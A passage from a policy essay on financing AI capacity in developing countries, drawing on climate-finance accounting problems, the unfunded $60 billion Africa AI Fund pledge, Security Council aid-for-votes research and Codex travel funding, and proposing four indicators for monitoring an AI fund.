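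Whether the money was additional is even harder to establish. Oxfam and the charity CARE's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* cites CARE's finding that only 7% of the climate finance reported from 2011 to 2020 was new and additional. CARE counted only money that donors gave on top of an old promise to spend 0.7% of national income on aid. This is a strict test, because a country that gives less than 0.7% fails it however much it spends on climate. But other evidence also suggests that climate money displaced other aid. Rivera and colleagues found that, excluding aid to Ukraine and money spent inside the donor countries, climate's share of rich countries' direct aid rose from about an eighth in 2015 to a fifth in 2024.

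Some donors also seem to have labeled ordinary projects as climate aid. Rivera and colleagues read the documents for 40 large projects that donors had marked as helping countries adapt to climate change, and the documents for 22 of them gave no climate purpose. One project marked for adaptation was a $636 million toll-road tunnel in Indonesia, financed by South Korea. Donors to an AI fund would face the same temptation, since almost any computer they buy for a ministry could be counted as AI capacity.

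A growing total can also hide a decline for the countries that need help most. The official climate finance total rose by about $21 billion between 2022 and 2024, but finance for low-income countries fell from $11.1 billion to $9.6 billion, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

The figures also come late. The OECD will not have the data for 2025, the last year of the promise, until 2027 at the earliest. With a similar delay, a four-year AI fund would close before anyone knew what donors had paid in its final year. The fund could avoid this by publishing each payment within a month. Its donors could also agree beforehand on what counts as AI and on a base year for measuring whether their money is additional.

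### The $60 billion for Africa and other AI pledges

On 4 April 2025, African leaders and officials at a summit in Kigali adopted the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (AI Expo Africa, 2025), which 52 countries signed. It included a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would combine public, private and philanthropic money, according to *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* (Khoza, 2025). The sum is about eleven times what the World Bank pays African countries in climate finance each year.

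The fund seems not to have progressed beyond its announcement. The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means* describes the declaration's "ambitions to raise" the $60 billion, which is more accurate wording than most headlines used. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reports that nine months later the fund was still largely on paper, and nobody had settled who would contribute or how it would work. No government, company or foundation appears to have reported paying into it since then, so there is no money yet to classify as a grant or a loan.

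A United Nations report mentioned the Kigali fund just before warning of AI announcements with no clear source of money, but it did not specify which announcements. The UN's own Global Fund for AI has no known pledges, so there are no known promises to check yet.

Later announcements often use looser words. When the African Development Bank and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026, they aimed to "mobilise up to" $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). By October they promised only to contribute to 25 million jobs. They may have made a better estimate, but the promise had become smaller and harder to check. The members of the East African Community have also committed to creating a regional AI fund, iAfrica reports. It too is supposed to mobilise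 public and private money.

A much smaller offer from the same Nairobi meeting is easier to check. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reports that an Italian-backed centre and Cineca, which runs the Leonardo supercomputer, announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 African innovators. That is about 11,500 hours each, enough to run an eight-chip server for 60 days. The whole offer would be worth only about $4 million, even at the October price for H100s. But the announcement includes the supplier, the quantity and the number of recipients, so an outsider could ask Cineca how many of the hours the recipients have used.

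A finance minister should put only the part with a signed agreement into next year's budget. For the Kigali fund, that is currently zero.

### What happened to aid when countries joined the Security Council

If the money arrives and the recipient then supports the donor's position on AI, the donor may have persuaded the government, bought its support, or chosen to help a government that was already friendly. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by studying the UN Security Council, where ten of the fifteen members hold their seats for two years and cannot stand for immediate re-election. A country's vote therefore becomes valuable when its term starts and loses most of that value when the term ends, and both dates are known in advance.

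*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) used American aid records from 1946 to 2001 to compare the aid developing countries received during their terms on the Council with what they received at other times. American aid rose by 59% when a country joined the Council, and UN aid rose by 8%. For a typical developing country, the American increase was about $16 million a year, twice what each vulnerable country would get from an equal split of the UN's proposed AI fund.

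Two patterns make innocent explanations for the increase less likely, such as a seat drawing attention to a country's poverty, or a country winning both aid and a seat because it was becoming more active abroad. Aid rose in the year a country was elected to its seat and fell back almost as soon as its term ended, but its needs and its diplomats' skills are unlikely to have changed that quickly. The increase was also larger in years with a major international crisis, when a vote was worth more, and countries could not have known years ahead that a crisis would fall in their term.

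Most of the rise in UN aid came through UNICEF, the children's agency, where the United States has long had a lot of influence. The researchers suspected that the US government was using the agency's money as well as its own.

But Kuziemko and Werker did not examine how the members voted. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, collected every vote on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015. They found that temporary members received extra money only if they voted with the United States. Friendly governments got the money directly from Washington, while less friendly ones got larger loans from the World Bank and the IMF. In the researchers' explanation, American voters dislike paying unfriendly governments, but few notice a loan from an international bank.

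Tanzania and Bangladesh illustrate the two channels, American aid and IMF loans. American aid to Tanzania rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in 1975, and Tanzania voted for every resolution that the United States supported. American aid to Bangladesh fell in 1979, during its term, but the IMF's loan commitments to it rose from nothing to $85 million that year and $400 million the next. Looking only at American aid would have suggested that Bangladesh got nothing for its votes.

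*Foreign aid funnel?* also gave countries invented but plausible terms on the Council, to see how often chance alone would produce such a strong link between membership and aid. The results largely confirmed the earlier findings.

According to Kuziemko and Werker, older research on aid and votes in the General Assembly had more mixed results and did little to show whether aid changed votes or votes attracted aid. Every state has a permanent vote there, so researchers have no sudden change to study. Even the Security Council studies cannot prove that any particular government sold its vote, since some would have supported the United States anyway. Those studies also concentrate on one donor, the United States, and *Strategies of a rising power* notes that researchers understand China's use of money for influence much less well.

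### What bought agreement would look like in AI talks

The Dialogue takes no binding decisions, so a seat there is probably worth much less than one on the Security Council. But some countries do gain temporary influence over AI rules. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will lead the talks on common understandings, and the first countries to ratify the agreement on China's new AI organisation can settle its procedures. If a donor were buying agreement, an outsider might see the following:

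- Help rises when a country takes on such a role and falls when it gives it up.
- Countries in the same role that oppose the donor get no increase.
- The increase is largest in a year with an important decision, such as the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.
- Governments that the donor's voters distrust get the help through a development bank or a UN agency.

To check whether aid buys agreement, a researcher would record each government's position before the grant and compare its funding with that of similar countries without the role. A donor that controls exports can do a government a favour without spending anything, so the comparison should also count help that no aid database records, such as a licence to buy advanced chips or a company's decision to build a data centre.

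A vote on the donor's side is weak evidence by itself that aid bought it. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the UN's scientific panel on AI. It is also an example in Dreher and colleagues, because its American aid nearly doubled when it joined the Security Council in 1968. But its government may have opposed the panel simply because it shares Washington's dislike of UN regulation. A sudden change of position just after a grant would be more suspicious, particularly if the government could give no reason for it.

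Even then, it will take a long time to gather enough cases for firm conclusions. Kuziemko and Werker had more than fifty years of data, while the Dialogue has met once and has two co-chairs at a time. For now, the most useful step is to publish every grant with its date so that researchers can run the test later. If they find that a donor bought agreement, the money will have led countries to object less, but it won't have answered their objection.

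### Whether paying for delegates gives them influence

Some help has the opposite effect and makes governments better at disagreeing with their donors. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two UN agencies, sets international food standards. The standards are voluntary, but the World Trade Organization uses them as a reference in disputes, so a limit on a toxin can determine whether a poor country can export its grain. From 2004 to 2015, the Codex Trust Fund helped delegates from developing countries attend the commission's meetings.

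The fund's evaluators credited it with helping many more countries attend meetings, but found much less evidence that those countries changed the standards. A delegate who arrives without data or instructions from home can do little more than listen. The second version of the fund, which began in 2016, therefore pays mainly for national work, such as setting up committees that decide what a country wants before its delegates go to a meeting.

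The original fund also paid for research that came closer to influence, testing sorghum for mould toxins in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan. Codex scientists need such data to set limits, and most of what they receive comes from richer countries and covers the foods eaten there. The equivalent for AI would be a Malawian team's results on how models fail in Chichewa.

Attendance can still change the result of a close vote. In 2012 the Commission approved limits on residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The United States wanted the limits, while the European Union and China opposed them. Two more opposing votes would have produced a tie. A donor that chose which delegates' travel to pay for could therefore have decided the outcome, which is a good reason to let an independent office choose the delegates by published rules.

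Travel funding for climate negotiators is harder to evaluate. The UN climate secretariat runs a fund that usually pays for two delegates from each eligible country, and for a third from the poorest countries and small islands if donations allow. Because the fund offers help to so many poor countries, few similar countries are left to compare them with. Two or three people also can't follow all the parallel meetings, so a country may attend the conference and still miss the session that matters to it.

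The small island states have achieved far more in climate talks than one would expect from their numbers. They negotiate as a group, share the work between delegations and have had advice from outside lawyers and scientists since the early 1990s. In 2015 they helped get the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement. They had also asked for compensation for climate damage since 1991, which rich countries strongly resisted, and in 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for such damage. They accepted travel money from rich countries for decades and kept making demands that those countries disliked, so at least here the money did not buy agreement.

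Their experience suggests that a shared team of experts helps more than paying for a few extra plane tickets, although the islands' moral case surely helped too. It also shows that winning agreement on a text does not by itself bring in the money. The damage fund started with only about $800 million in pledges, according to Oxfam, while campaigners put the needs in the hundreds of billions a year.

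An evaluator of AI talks should record whether each delegation attended, what it proposed, and which donors opposed the proposals that succeeded. When a proposal succeeds despite a donor's opposition, that is good evidence that the donor's travel money did not buy agreement.

### Four indicators for an AI fund

A fund could publish four figures each year at little cost. Each needs a second check, because people will try to improve any figure that affects their money or reputation.

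| Indicator | How someone could game it | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pledged money paid out | Donors pay a UN agency in December and call the money delivered | Count it when the national centre receives or spends it |
| Trained staff still in post after three years | The centre leaves out people who quit early, or keeps idle staff on the payroll | Count everyone who started, and ask what they worked on last month |
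| Proposals tabled by recipients | Consultants write them, or a ministry splits one idea into ten | Publish who drafted each one, and count those that changed a text |
| Votes against donors | Recipients oppose donors only on questions that donors don't care about | Ask donors to list the important votes in advance |

The share of pledges paid out also rises if donors promise less. A fund that receives all of a $10 million pledge scores 100%, while one that receives $600 million of a $1 billion pledge scores 60%. Funds should therefore publish the amounts next to the percentage.

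The staff retention figure should include people who leave Malawi's AI centre but still work on AI elsewhere in the country. An engineer who leaves for a company in London is a loss to the country, but one who moves to the health ministry may be more useful there. Otherwise the centre might protect its score by refusing to lend its best engineer to a hospital.

Votes against donors are the hardest measure to interpret, because there is no correct number. A government may agree with its donors for good reasons, and opposing them every time wouldn't show independent judgment either. Many UN bodies decide by consensus, which leaves no votes to count. There, an evaluator could compare each recipient's written comments with its donors' positions, from before the first payment until a few years after the last. If Malawi agreed with a donor on half of the disputed points before the grant, on nearly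 all of them during it and on half again afterwards, the fund's board would have good reason to investigate.
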